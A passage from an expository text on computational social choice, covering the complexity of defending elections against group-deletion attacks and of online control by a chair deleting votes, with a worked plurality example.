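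In each of the first four groups, the two leads add up to 20. With two protected groups, the leads over b must therefore add up to exactly 11. Groups 2 and 3 work, and so do groups 1 and 4. Protecting groups 3 and 4, where a has its largest leads over b, lets c win. With many groups, the defender has to find a fixed number of values with a given sum, which is NP-complete when the values are large. Dey and colleagues base their proof on this problem.

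Finding a defence is computationally hard, but checking a proposed one is much easier, so the hardness hinders the defender rather than the attacker. The attacker only wants to change the winner and can therefore use the greedy destructive method, applied to unprotected groups instead of votes.

If both sides can choose only a few groups, the defender can use this easy check to search for a defence:

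1. Find an attack that would succeed against the current defence. If there is none, the defence works.
2. Any working defence must protect at least one of the attacked groups. Try adding each of them in turn.
3. Repeat until the defence works or has used up its limit.

If the attacker can attack 5 groups and the defender can protect 4, an algorithm has to check at most 5⁴ = 625 possible defences, however many groups the election has. Dey and colleagues show that a similarly efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist if only one of the two limits is small. They also propose two simpler greedy methods, which worked well in their experiments.

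If the attacker must choose first and the defender can then save some of the attacked groups, the attacker faces the hard problem of finding an attack that succeeds whichever groups the defender saves. This problem is W[1]-hard even when both limits are small, and coNP-hard under plurality with three alternatives. (A problem is coNP-hard if it is at least as hard as showing that an NP problem has no solution.) A defender who can react to attacks is therefore in a better position, at least computationally, than one who must commit in advance.

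### Votes that arrive one at a time

So far, the chair has known every vote before deleting any. In 2012 Edith Hemaspaandra, Lane Hemaspaandra and Jörg Rothe studied a chair who sees the votes one at a time and must decide whether to delete each one before seeing the next. They asked whether the chair can guarantee success whatever the later voters do.

When all the votes are known, a list of deletions is enough to prove that the chair can succeed. Here the chair needs a plan that responds to every possible sequence of later votes. For some specially constructed voting rules, deciding whether such a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even with two alternatives. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and it contains the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of deletions is limited to a constant, the problem can still be coNP-complete.

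Under plurality, however, the problem is easy. Suppose the chair wants c to win alone, u voters have yet to vote, and the chair has k deletions left. In the worst case, all u voters choose c's strongest rival, and the chair can delete at most k of their votes. So the chair can guarantee success exactly when

score(c) > score of the strongest rival + max(u − k, 0).

If c leads by 6 to 4 with five voters to come, the chair needs four deletions available to be certain that c wins. The chair may not need any of them, so shouldn't use them too early. If the next vote is for the rival, the chair can let it stand, because c still leads by 6 to 5 and the chair can delete all four remaining votes if necessary. If the vote after that is also for the rival, the chair has to delete it, since a 6–6 tie would leave c dependent on the last three voters.

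Before anyone has voted, no number of deletions can guarantee that c wins, because the chair can remove every vote for a rival but can't make anyone vote for c.
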